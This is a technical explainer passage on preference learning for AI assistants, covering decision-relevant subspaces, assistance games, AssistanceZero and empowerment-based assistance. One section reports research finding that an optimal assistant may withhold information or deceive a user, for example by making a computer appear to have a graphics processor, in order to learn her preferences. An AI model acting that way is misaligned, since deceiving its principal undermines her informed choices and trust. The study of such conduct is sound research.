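Suppose the assistant knows that its principal's weight on food is between 0.3 and 0.6, on quiet between 0.1 and 0.5, and on low price between 0.1 and 0.3. Restaurant C is then never the best choice, because low price would need a larger weight to make up for C's lower scores on food and quiet. Only A and B are reachable, so the subspace is a single line in the direction (−2, 6, −1), and d* is 1. The assistant can choose the restaurant with one measurement, the difference in value between B and A. The result would be 0.6 for both Ana and Cleo, so the assistant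 would not learn that their weights differ.

If the weight on low price could be as high as 0.8, restaurant C would become reachable. With weights of 0.35, 0.2 and 0.7, for example, C is worth 8.05, A 7.6 and B 7.4. The difference between C and A is (−5, 4, 2), which points in a new direction, so d* rises to 2. The restaurants are the same, but the assistant needs to learn more because it knew less about the person's values at the start.

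The number of dimensions in the theorem is the number of separate comparisons the assistant must be able to make, not a number of bits. Choosing between A and B needs at most one bit, but the measurement that settles the choice gives an exact number.

### Why these directions are enough

The proof compares two weight vectors in W that give the same results on measurements covering every direction in S. Because W is convex, every point on the straight line between them is also a possible set of values. Let x be a best option at one end of the line. If x stops being best somewhere along the line, there is a last point at which it is still best, and there it ties with a neighbouring option y that then overtakes it. Both options are reachable, so the difference between them lies in S and the measurements cover it. Since the measurements give the same results at both ends, the comparison between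 x and y is the same all along the line. If they tie at one point, they tie at every point, so y can't overtake x. The two weight vectors therefore have the same best options.

Conversely, suppose the measurements don't capture the difference between two neighbours x and y that tie for best at some point in W. Then some change to the weights at that point makes y better than x without changing any of the results. Because W is open, a small enough change of this kind stays inside it. The assistant therefore cannot tell apart two possible sets of values that have different best options.

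This argument covers only neighbouring options that tie, whereas S contains the difference between any two reachable options. Bennouna and colleagues extended it to every pair by showing that a chain of neighbours connects any two reachable options, and that the two options in each link tie for best somewhere in W. The difference between the ends of the chain is the sum of the differences between neighbours. An assistant usually needs only one best option, but they also proved that finding one requires the same measurements as finding all of them, which isn't obvious.

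When the assistant knows nothing about the weights, every difference between options matters, but some information is still irrelevant, such as the weight on political causes in the first dinner example. Some combinations of weights can be irrelevant too. Suppose an assistant divides ten free hours between reading, running and piano practice. If every hour becomes more valuable by the same amount, all plans gain equally, so the assistant needs only the differences between the three values. Missing one of those differences can lead to a much worse plan. Bennouna and colleagues proved that with no prior knowledge and an insufficient set of measurements, any method of choosing can lose an arbitrarily large amount of value.

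### What the assistant already knows

If an assistant knows some relation between the weights exactly, W is no longer open. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. Each direction the assistant needs must be a combination of directions it already knows and directions it measures.

The dinner shows how this helps. Suppose the assistant can ask only about one weight at a time. Comparing A with B involves all three weights, so it has to ask three questions even though d* is 1. If it knows that the weights add up to 1, it can replace w₃ with 1 − w₁ − w₂, and the condition for choosing B becomes

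7w₂ > 1 + w₁

Two questions are now enough. For Ana, 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 is greater than 1.5, so the assistant books B.

So the form of the questions can matter as much as the number of relevant directions. People may find it easier to compare two restaurants than to say how much weight they give to quiet, and here the comparison is also more efficient. However, if the assistant can ask only certain questions, finding the smallest set of them that is sufficient can be computationally intractable, even when the assistant already knows S.

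### Whom to interview and which streets to survey

Bennouna and colleagues applied the theorem to an employer who wants to hire the best 20 of 100 candidates. The employer must decide in advance whom to interview, and each interview reveals a candidate's exact value. Before the interviews, the employer knows each candidate's grades and years of experience, and knows that value is roughly a weighted sum of the two, with both weights between 4 and 5. The researchers varied how far a candidate's true value could depart from this sum. They then repeated the calculation with a limit of eight hires from each of four experience groups.

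| Uncertainty about candidates | Interviews needed, limit of 20 hires | Interviews needed, with group limits as well |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 | 8 |
| Low | 24 | 28 |
| High | 31 | 43 |
| Highest | 52 | 70 |

With only the overall limit, the candidates fell into three groups. The employer could hire the strongest and reject the weakest without meeting them, but had to interview those in between. The middle group grew as uncertainty increased. The candidates were simulated and the interviews were always accurate, so the exact numbers mean little for a real employer. But the pattern follows from the theorem, because an interview is useful only if the candidate might fall on either side of the line between hiring and rejection.

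The employer needed more information with the group limits at three of the four levels, even though the limits only remove possible teams. A limit on one group creates a new cutoff within it, and the places it frees up go to candidates who would otherwise have had no chance. The employer therefore has to compare people whose order didn't matter before.

The same thing happens at dinner when B is full. C was never the best of the three restaurants under the original ranges, but it may be better than A. To choose between them, the assistant needs to know −5w₁ + 4w₂ + 2w₃, which its earlier measurement of B against A may not determine. An assistant that has learned only what its first task required can be unprepared when an option disappears.

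In the 2026 paper, Bennouna and colleagues also considered a city that plans to build a subway between two points and must decide which streets to survey. They used a street map of a real US neighbourhood and roughly estimated each street's cost from its length. When the true costs could differ from the estimates by up to 7 per cent, the streets worth surveying formed a loop, made up of the route with the lowest estimated cost and an alternative that might be cheaper. One street inside the loop did not need surveying because it was one-way in the wrong direction.

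When the estimates could be wrong by 99 per cent, the city had to survey nearly every street. The exceptions included streets that no route could use and streets that every route had to use. An unavoidable street adds the same cost to every route, so it can't affect which is cheapest. It still adds to the total, so a city that surveyed only the streets that could affect its choice of route would know where to build its subway but might have little idea what the subway would cost.

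### Finding the subspace is hard

The theorem defines which measurements matter, but an assistant still has to find them. Bennouna and colleagues' method starts with one reachable option and repeatedly searches for another whose difference from the first points in a new direction. It stops after finding d* of these. Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Modern software can solve many such programs of moderate size, but the time needed can grow very quickly as they get larger.

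Ye and colleagues proved that computing d* is *NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every problem unless P = NP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Their proof uses route-finding, where working out which directions matter may require knowing whether any allowed change in road lengths would put a particular road on a shortest route. In a suitably designed road network, that can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. They also proved that deciding whether the assistant needs to measure anything at all is coNP-hard, which likewise rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

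These results concern a list of measurements that works for every weight vector in W. An assistant usually has one principal in front of it. Ye and colleagues therefore define *pointwise sufficiency*, which requires only that some option is best for every weight vector that fits this principal's answers. Their method for achieving it works like this:

1. Take any weight vector that fits the answers so far and find its best option.
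2. Check whether some other vector that fits the answers would make a neighbouring option better. If not, choose the current option and stop.
3. Otherwise, move in a straight line from the first vector towards the other until the current option first ties with a neighbour. Measure the difference between those two options and return to step 1.

The method always measures at the first tie because, further along the line, the current option may already have lost to another, so a later tie might not affect the decision. This way every question concerns a relevant direction, and the method needs at most d* questions. It runs in polynomial time if W has a simple enough description and the option set is *nondegenerate*, meaning that no corner of it has more constraints meeting there than are needed to fix its position. Without nondegeneracy, even checking pointwise sufficiency is coNP-hard.

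The questions can also carry over from one person to the next. Suppose n people face the same option set, and their values are independent draws from the same population. The assistant works through them in turn, keeps every question it has used, and adds new ones only when the old ones aren't enough. At most d* people can make it add a question. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the final list fails for a new person is no more than

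(4/n)(6d* + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The failure rate therefore falls roughly as d*/n, regardless of the total number of features. The guarantee is weak for small samples. With d* = 7 and δ = 0.05, it allows a failure rate of about 18 per cent after 1,000 people and 1.8 per cent after 10,000. The method could do much better on an ordinary problem, but Ye and colleagues constructed problems on which it needs a number of samples proportional to d* divided by the desired failure rate.

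The researchers tested a version of the method on a grid of streets with 40 unknown costs and 70 possible routes. Only seven dimensions mattered, and the method found nearly all of them quickly. With the same amount of data, a program that learned to predict costs within this smaller space chose better routes than one that tried to predict all 40. The researchers had given one corridor of streets much lower costs than the rest, so that the best route always stayed inside it. The experiment shows that an assistant can benefit when few dimensions matter, but not how often this happens.

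### Interacting values, near-best options and missing features

All of these results assume that the reward is a weighted sum, but many values don't combine that way. A good wine list may be worth more when the food is good, and the risk of missing a flight may matter far more before a wedding than before a holiday. A designer can sometimes handle this by adding a feature for the combination, which makes the list of weights longer. Bennouna and colleagues (2026) showed that the condition for sufficiency also holds when a plan consists of yes-or-no choices, but their method for computing S does not work in that case. More general reward functions remain an open problem.

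The theorem also assumes that the assistant must find the very best option, so a direction belongs to S even if ignoring it would leave the principal only slightly worse off. Suppose a fourth restaurant matches B except that it is slightly cheaper and slightly noisier. To be certain of the best choice, the assistant would have to learn exactly how its principal trades price against quiet, although she would hardly notice the difference between the two restaurants. Allowing a small regret should reduce the number of measurements, just as it reduces the number of bits, but no one has yet found an equivalent theorem for near-best options.

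People can't report their values exactly either. Bennouna and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficient list still leads to a best option if the errors in the answers are small enough. How small they must be depends on the principal. If she is close to indifferent between two options, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, but she will then lose little by it.

An assistant can work with noisy answers and more complicated rewards if it gives up the guarantee. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) taught simulated robots and a language system by asking which of two examples was better. The usual method picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the parameters of the reward function. They instead picked the question after which the remaining plausible reward functions would agree most closely about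 behaviour, for instance by ranking examples in the same way. Few questions then concern a parameter that affects only a few rare cases. Their method did up to 85 per cent better than the usual one at learning rewards that worked in a new setting. The designer has to supply examples of the situations in which the system will act, which are used to determine which disagreements matter there.

Finally, the assistant must know every feature on which its options differ. It finds the decision-relevant subspace by subtracting one option's scores from another's, so the result omits any feature it hasn't scored. If restaurant B donates part of each bill to a campaign that Ana opposes, the true difference between B and A has a fourth entry. The assistant could measure her weights on food, quiet and price perfectly, confirm by this method that those measurements were sufficient, and still book the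 wrong restaurant.

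## What an optimal assistant learns in an assistance game

An assistant's objective in an assistance game doesn't reward knowledge for its own sake, so an optimal assistant asks, watches or waits only when what it learns could improve a later action.

### A question worth postponing

Suppose Ana is speaking at a conference. Her assistant must buy her train ticket today and book her a hotel next week, either a lively one in the centre or a quiet one by the river. The hotel she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. The assistant thinks she is equally likely to prefer either one. Asking her which she prefers takes 1 off the value she gets. There is also a 40 per cent chance that the organisers will put all speakers in a guest house, which is worth 8 to her. The assistant will find out by next week whether this will happen.

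| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4 |
| Ask today | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 8.2 |
| Wait, and ask only if she needs a hotel | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (10 − 1) = 8.6 |

An assistant that only compares asking Ana today with never asking will ask today. If it plans ahead, it will instead buy the ticket now, since the ticket is right whichever hotel she likes, and wait to ask about the hotel. Waiting gains 0.4, which is the chance that the question turns out to be unnecessary multiplied by the burden of asking it. If Ana will be out of reach next week, the assistant should ask today. If she books a hotel for her own holiday in the meantime, the assistant may learn the answer by watching.

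A system that learns a reward function first and acts afterwards has to ask questions before it knows which answers it will need. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* criticizes machine learning in general on similar grounds: people often supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what information would help, and a demonstration may contain more information than the system needs. The paper proposes that the person and the machine communicate throughout learning instead. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) reports that neural networks trained this way developed strategies for sharing information, seeking it and answering questions.

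### Planning over beliefs

The assistant's problem is easiest to state when the person's policy is fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues credit *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) with showing that finding the best response to such a policy is equivalent to solving a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP is a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state of the world. Here the hidden part is the reward parameter θ, and the person's actions are evidence about it.

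When the person takes action a_H in state s, the assistant updates its belief b with Bayes' rule, where π_H is the person's policy:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

This raises the probability of the values under which that action was likely. The most that the assistant can expect to achieve from state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = max over a_R of E[R + γV(s′, b′)]

Learning affects this formula only through b′ in the last term. This extends the value of information from a single choice to all later choices. The assistant will accept a smaller reward now to make an observation only if different results would lead to different plans later.

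Finding the assistant's best policy is hard because the assistant must plan for every belief it might come to hold. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a *hidden-goal* problem, where the assistant sees the world and the person's actions but not the person's goal. They proved that finding the best policy is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The result holds even when every action has only one possible outcome, because the person may still act randomly.

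In the problems their proof uses, however, the person acts as if at random, and nothing they do reveals the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call these cases pathological and expect real people to be more informative.

Choosing the best policies for both players can be even harder. If each player sees only part of the world, the problem is *NEXP-hard*, as Emmons and colleagues note, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general.

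### A simple rule that is nearly optimal

Fern and colleagues also defined a class of problems in which help is easy to accept and harmless to ignore. Before each action the person takes, the assistant offers to help with one possible action, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. The person accepts if the action suits their goal and otherwise carries on. The assistant's regret is the number of offers the person turns down.

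Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a short-sighted rule comes close to optimal. Under this rule, the assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability.

Each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited goals that hold at least half of it, the refusal rules out all of those goals. If the offered action suited less than half, whatever the person did instead also suits less than half, because the assistant had picked the action that suited the most. A person whose goal has prior probability p will therefore refuse at most log₂(1/p) times, and the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the person will refuse at most ten offers, however long the task.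 In some problems, every assistant must expect at least half as many refusals as the entropy bound allows.

The assistant may never learn which goal is the true one, but it can still open a door that all the remaining goals require.

Fern and colleagues tested related short-sighted rules on 12 graduate students, who collected objects in a grid of 49 rooms while the assistant opened doors for them. The assistant saved them 51 to 55 per cent of their actions, compared with 25 per cent for opening doors at random and 78 per cent for an assistant that knew the goal. In simulations, looking up to three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Planning ahead added little here because people reveal their goal as they head for it, so the assistant doesn't need to take extra actions to find out what it is.

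### Building a house without knowing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger problem, a Minecraft game with at least 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions. They first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. Working with a simulated player, these assistants built between 0 and 7 per cent of the house. Most of the blocks they placed early in training were wrong, so they learned to place hardly any.

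AssistanceZero, the method they developed instead, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move. In the house-building game, these depend on the player's next action and on a plan the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts what the player will do next and how likely the plan is to have each type of block at each location. The search uses these predictions to estimate the average reward of each possible action.

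With the same simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The number of actions the player took fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house they finished rose from 71 to 80 per cent. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training. But it was almost no use without a memory of earlier steps, which suggests that much of its skill came from working out the plan from the player's past actions.

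Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with a more realistic simulated player and compared it with two other assistants. The first learned to predict players' actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The second started from the first and also learned to imitate a human expert helping players.

| Assistant | House finished | Player's actions | Built by assistant |
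|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Action predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitator of a human expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built a house five times, first for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

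The assistant did all this without singling out one plan. Its network gives separate probabilities for ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, so it can be confident about a wall while knowing almost nothing about the roof. A block that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so leaving aside later effects, it is worth placing when p is above one half.

The comparison with current training methods is less conclusive. The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for commercial assistants, because it doesn't transfer easily to a two-player game.

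### Learning what each signal calls for

An assistant can also improve without estimating θ. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then see the reward. Their assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each action the person can take. That algorithm picks the response whenever the person takes the action, then adjusts according to the reward. The assistant thus learns which response suits each action.

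The person also has to send useful signals. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The person's algorithm avoids searching through them by using diminishing returns, since each new combination of signal and response adds less the more combinations the pair already have. Efficient methods for problems of this kind reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, and the pair's regret is measured against that fraction. The proof that no efficient algorithm can do better assumes that RP and NP differ, meaning that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP.

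The two players must also learn to coordinate, so the person's algorithm rarely changes its policy, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the policy does change. Their regret against the 1 − 1/e benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If they agree in advance on a code for announcing policy changes, it grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate. Cutting the bound on average regret per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and 100 times as many with it.

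These guarantees require the person to follow the algorithm too, and the assistant to see the true reward after every round. Real people probably wouldn't reliably follow the algorithm or reveal the true reward. The guarantees also assume that preferences don't change in response to what the players do.

### Actions chosen to be understood

In some games, a single action can reveal the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that starts as two stacked blocks. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

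A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as they would alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must put the next block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can put it in either place, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If the robot starts with probability b that the person wants the wide shape, a block at the side raises this to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, that move already rules out the wide shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

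A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person chooses actions to be understood. Someone who wants the tall shape would then put the block on top, since nobody who wants the wide shape would do that. If the person puts the block at the side instead, the robot concludes that they want the wide shape and puts its own block there too. The person loses nothing by signalling, because they can build the tall shape in either order.

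Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning solves the game if every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The computing time is proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of actions the person has and the number the robot has. But two goals can't share a signalling action, so there can't be more goals than actions. The house-building game has far too many goals for one action to determine the plan.

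A pragmatic robot can also misread someone who isn't signalling. A person who wants the tall shape but puts the first block at the side out of habit will get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry that a pragmatic robot reacts more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. This is a good argument if people know the convention or can learn it quickly. The only test was a set of calculations for the block example, so it is unclear how people would behave.

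### When an optimal assistant hides information

Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant should sometimes hide information from its principal, even when it shares her goals. In their example, a person wants to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics processors. She asks for a list of available versions, only some of which are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which ones are, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. If only one of four versions is compatible and she would otherwise choose blindly, this raises her chance of success from 25% to 100%.

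Removing a version is an *observation-interfering* action, which means that it gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world. It can still help her if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, because the shortened list then shows her which versions work, which the full list doesn't. This is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker who uses it correctly, because that theorem concerns a single decision-maker, and here the list depends on what a second player knows.

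Emmons and colleagues therefore also defined interference for whole policies, taking into account what the person can infer from knowing the policy. They proved that every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. The assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can send messages freely or knows nothing that the person doesn't. In practice, messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them, so the assistant may still have some reason to interfere.

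An assistant can also have a more troubling reason to interfere with what a person sees, which is to learn her preferences. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers, neither of which has a graphics processor. She cares a little about who made the main processor and a great deal about whether a computer has a graphics processor, and the assistant will later have to choose a computer for her. The assistant can learn the preference it will need by making one of the two computers appear to have a graphics processor. If she always picks the computer she likes better, this deception is part of the best policy, and it counts as interference under both definitions. If the assistant can easily ask her what she prefers, it can learn this without deceiving her, and this reason for deception disappears.

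Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. In one example, one of two settings for a command is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Under their formula for such mistakes, a person earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The theorem about free information doesn't apply because this person doesn't always make the best use of information.

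Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though few users know the policy that well.

### Wrong models, missing goals and undecided people

Any method that infers a goal from behaviour needs a model of how the person acts. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two of them assumed that players choose nearly optimal actions. These two predicted people's actions badly and finished almost the whole house within ten minutes, whereas real people finished 80 per cent. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted actions well but finished at most 41 per cent in that time, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 75 per cent. Assistants trained with the two near-optimal models performed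 worst when paired with the other simulated players. An assistant that plans well can therefore still help badly because it expects the person to be more efficient than she is.

The prior matters as well. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with zero probability stays at zero whatever the person does. Fern and colleagues measured the effect of an inaccurate prior on their short-sighted rule. If the true probabilities of the goals are P and the assistant uses Q, the expected number of refusals is at most

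H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

where H(P) is the entropy of the true probabilities and the second term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far Q is from P. An assistant that knows only the list of goals can treat them all as equally likely, and the person will refuse at most log₂ of their number. If Q gives zero probability to a goal the person might have, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee is lost.

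Fern and colleagues assume that a designer can list the possible goals in advance, and they say it is unclear how an assistant could learn the list by watching the person. An incomplete list may still be useful when the person can ignore bad offers. It is more dangerous when the assistant acts on its own, because if the person's true goal is missing, the assistant may become certain that the best match on its list is the true one. The house-building game avoids this problem because its grid can represent every possible house, but nobody has a comparable way to represent every set of values a person might hold.

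The players in that study also knew exactly what they wanted, because the game showed them a blueprint. The person in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* is still finding out, and may choose an option just to try it. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of that paper's co-authors explains that the robot can help only if the person's behaviour communicates enough information about which option is best. The person doesn't have to convey how good every option is, but someone who is still learning may not be able to show even which one is best. The review also describes the paper's models of human learning as unrealistic and its setting as very simple, with no surrounding world for the actions to change.

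## Helping without a model of the person's goals

An assistant can sometimes help people without finding out what they want. If boxes block every way out of a room, moving one will probably help whoever is inside, wherever they are going. An assistant built on this principle tries to increase what the person can do, without estimating their goals, and leaves the person to choose.

### Empowerment

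*Empowerment* measures how strongly a person's actions influence future states of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

E(s) = max over p of I(A; S_T | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the resulting state, and p is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the resulting state. Because of the maximum, E depends on what the person could do rather than what they will do.

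If every action has a certain result, E is log₂ of the number of states the person can reach in T steps. Suppose someone stands on a 5 × 5 grid and can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. With T = 1, and counting only the person's position as the state:

| Position | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Corner, one exit blocked by a box | 2 | 1 |
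| Corner, both exits blocked | 1 | 0 |

An assistant that clears one of the two blocked exits raises the person's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. If the floor were so slippery that each step led to a random cell, the person could end up in many places but would have no empowerment, because their actions would not affect where they went.

The formula contains no reward function, but the assistant still has to know which actions the person can take and what they would lead to. A designer also has to choose the horizon T and decide what counts as a different state.

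In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use empowerment successfully to assist real people. They added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions. They first compared this assistant with one that inferred goals, in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

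| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further evidence, so the assistants never corrected their mistake. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took longer. When the assistant had a short, accurate list of goals, inferring the goal worked better.

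Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls. Computing empowerment exactly took too long, so they trained the copilot with a bonus based on the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus. But when they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented people from landing. A landed craft has few places left to go, so a bonus for keeping options open can work against what the person wants.

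### From empowerment to reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour. Their *effective empowerment* is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is the person's action at step t and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The assistant learns to increase it in four repeated steps:

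1. Record the person and the assistant acting together.
2. Train one network to tell the futures that followed a given state and action from futures taken from elsewhere in the recordings. Train another to do this without seeing the person's action.
3. Subtract the second network's score from the first to estimate how much the person's action changed the chance of that future.
4. Use the difference as the assistant's reward.

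They tested the method in Overcooked with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline. It did about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse than random actions in the third.

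Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, E, and the reward a person can expect. Let J be the person's expected reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let β measure how consistently the person picks better actions. If γ is close enough to 1, then

J ≥ (e/β) √E

where e is about 2.718. With β = 5 and E = 0.25, for example, J is at least 0.27. This is only a lower bound, so an assistant can raise E without raising J. And because J is an average, the theorem promises nothing to a person with one particular reward function.

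The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over states, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable. Real preferences are uneven, since people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. Myers and colleagues say that for other reward distributions, the objective needs a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. To calculate it, the assistant would need to know something about people's values in general, though not about this person's in particular.

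Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly the uncorrected measure can fail. Suppose a person might have any of four goals, and an assistant can give her one of two control panels for three steps. The first has seven switches, none of which affects any of the goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets her reach whichever goal she likes. She can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would give her the useless panel. (This version of empowerment counts whole histories. Counting only final states gives 6 bits against 2.3, and the same choice.)

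Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by counting goals instead of states. They define a person's power as

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal g the person might have, and C(g) is the probability that they would attain it if they tried, with later success counting for less. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, two goals the person is certain to attain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. The useless switches add nothing unless a goal in the sum involves them, so somebody has to decide which goals to include. The assistant also needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal.

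Under this measure, an assistant stops adding options when a longer list would cause too many mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. With 19 options, though, a person picks the one she wants only 53 per cent of the time. If the assistant knew enough to narrow the list to two options, including the right one, she would pick it 95 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the assistant weights each goal by its probability and updates the weights as it watches the person. This would bring back much of the assistance game.

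### Stopping where the person has a decision to make

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment to language models that complete code. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The assistant should therefore write those words and stop when the programmer has a real choice.

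To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text that followed. They multiplied these probabilities and ended the completion before the product fell below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The product is 0.86 after three pieces and 0.43 after four, so the assistant learns to write three and stop.

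Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained version of the same model that could write at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, and 78 per cent said they would prefer the trained one. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. All the tasks were self-contained programming puzzles, so the results may not carry over to larger projects.

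The assistant doesn't infer what an individual programmer wants, but it relies on a model of what programmers usually write, which contains a lot of information about their usual goals. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to importance, since a variable's name can be difficult to predict even when the choice matters little.

### Acting before the goal is known

Sometimes an assistant has to start work before its principal can tell it the goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe this as a *delayed-specification assistance game*. The assistant begins with probabilities over possible reward functions, learns nothing more until time t, and then learns the true one exactly. Its best policy before t maximises the expected value of

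R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(s_{t−1}) + γᵗV*(s_t)

R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the possible reward functions. V*(s) is the average of the most the assistant could achieve from s under each of those functions. The last term rewards the assistant for being able to pursue many goals when it receives the true one.

One of Turner and colleagues' examples is a driver waiting for a passenger. With invented values for each request, the driver's choice might look like this:

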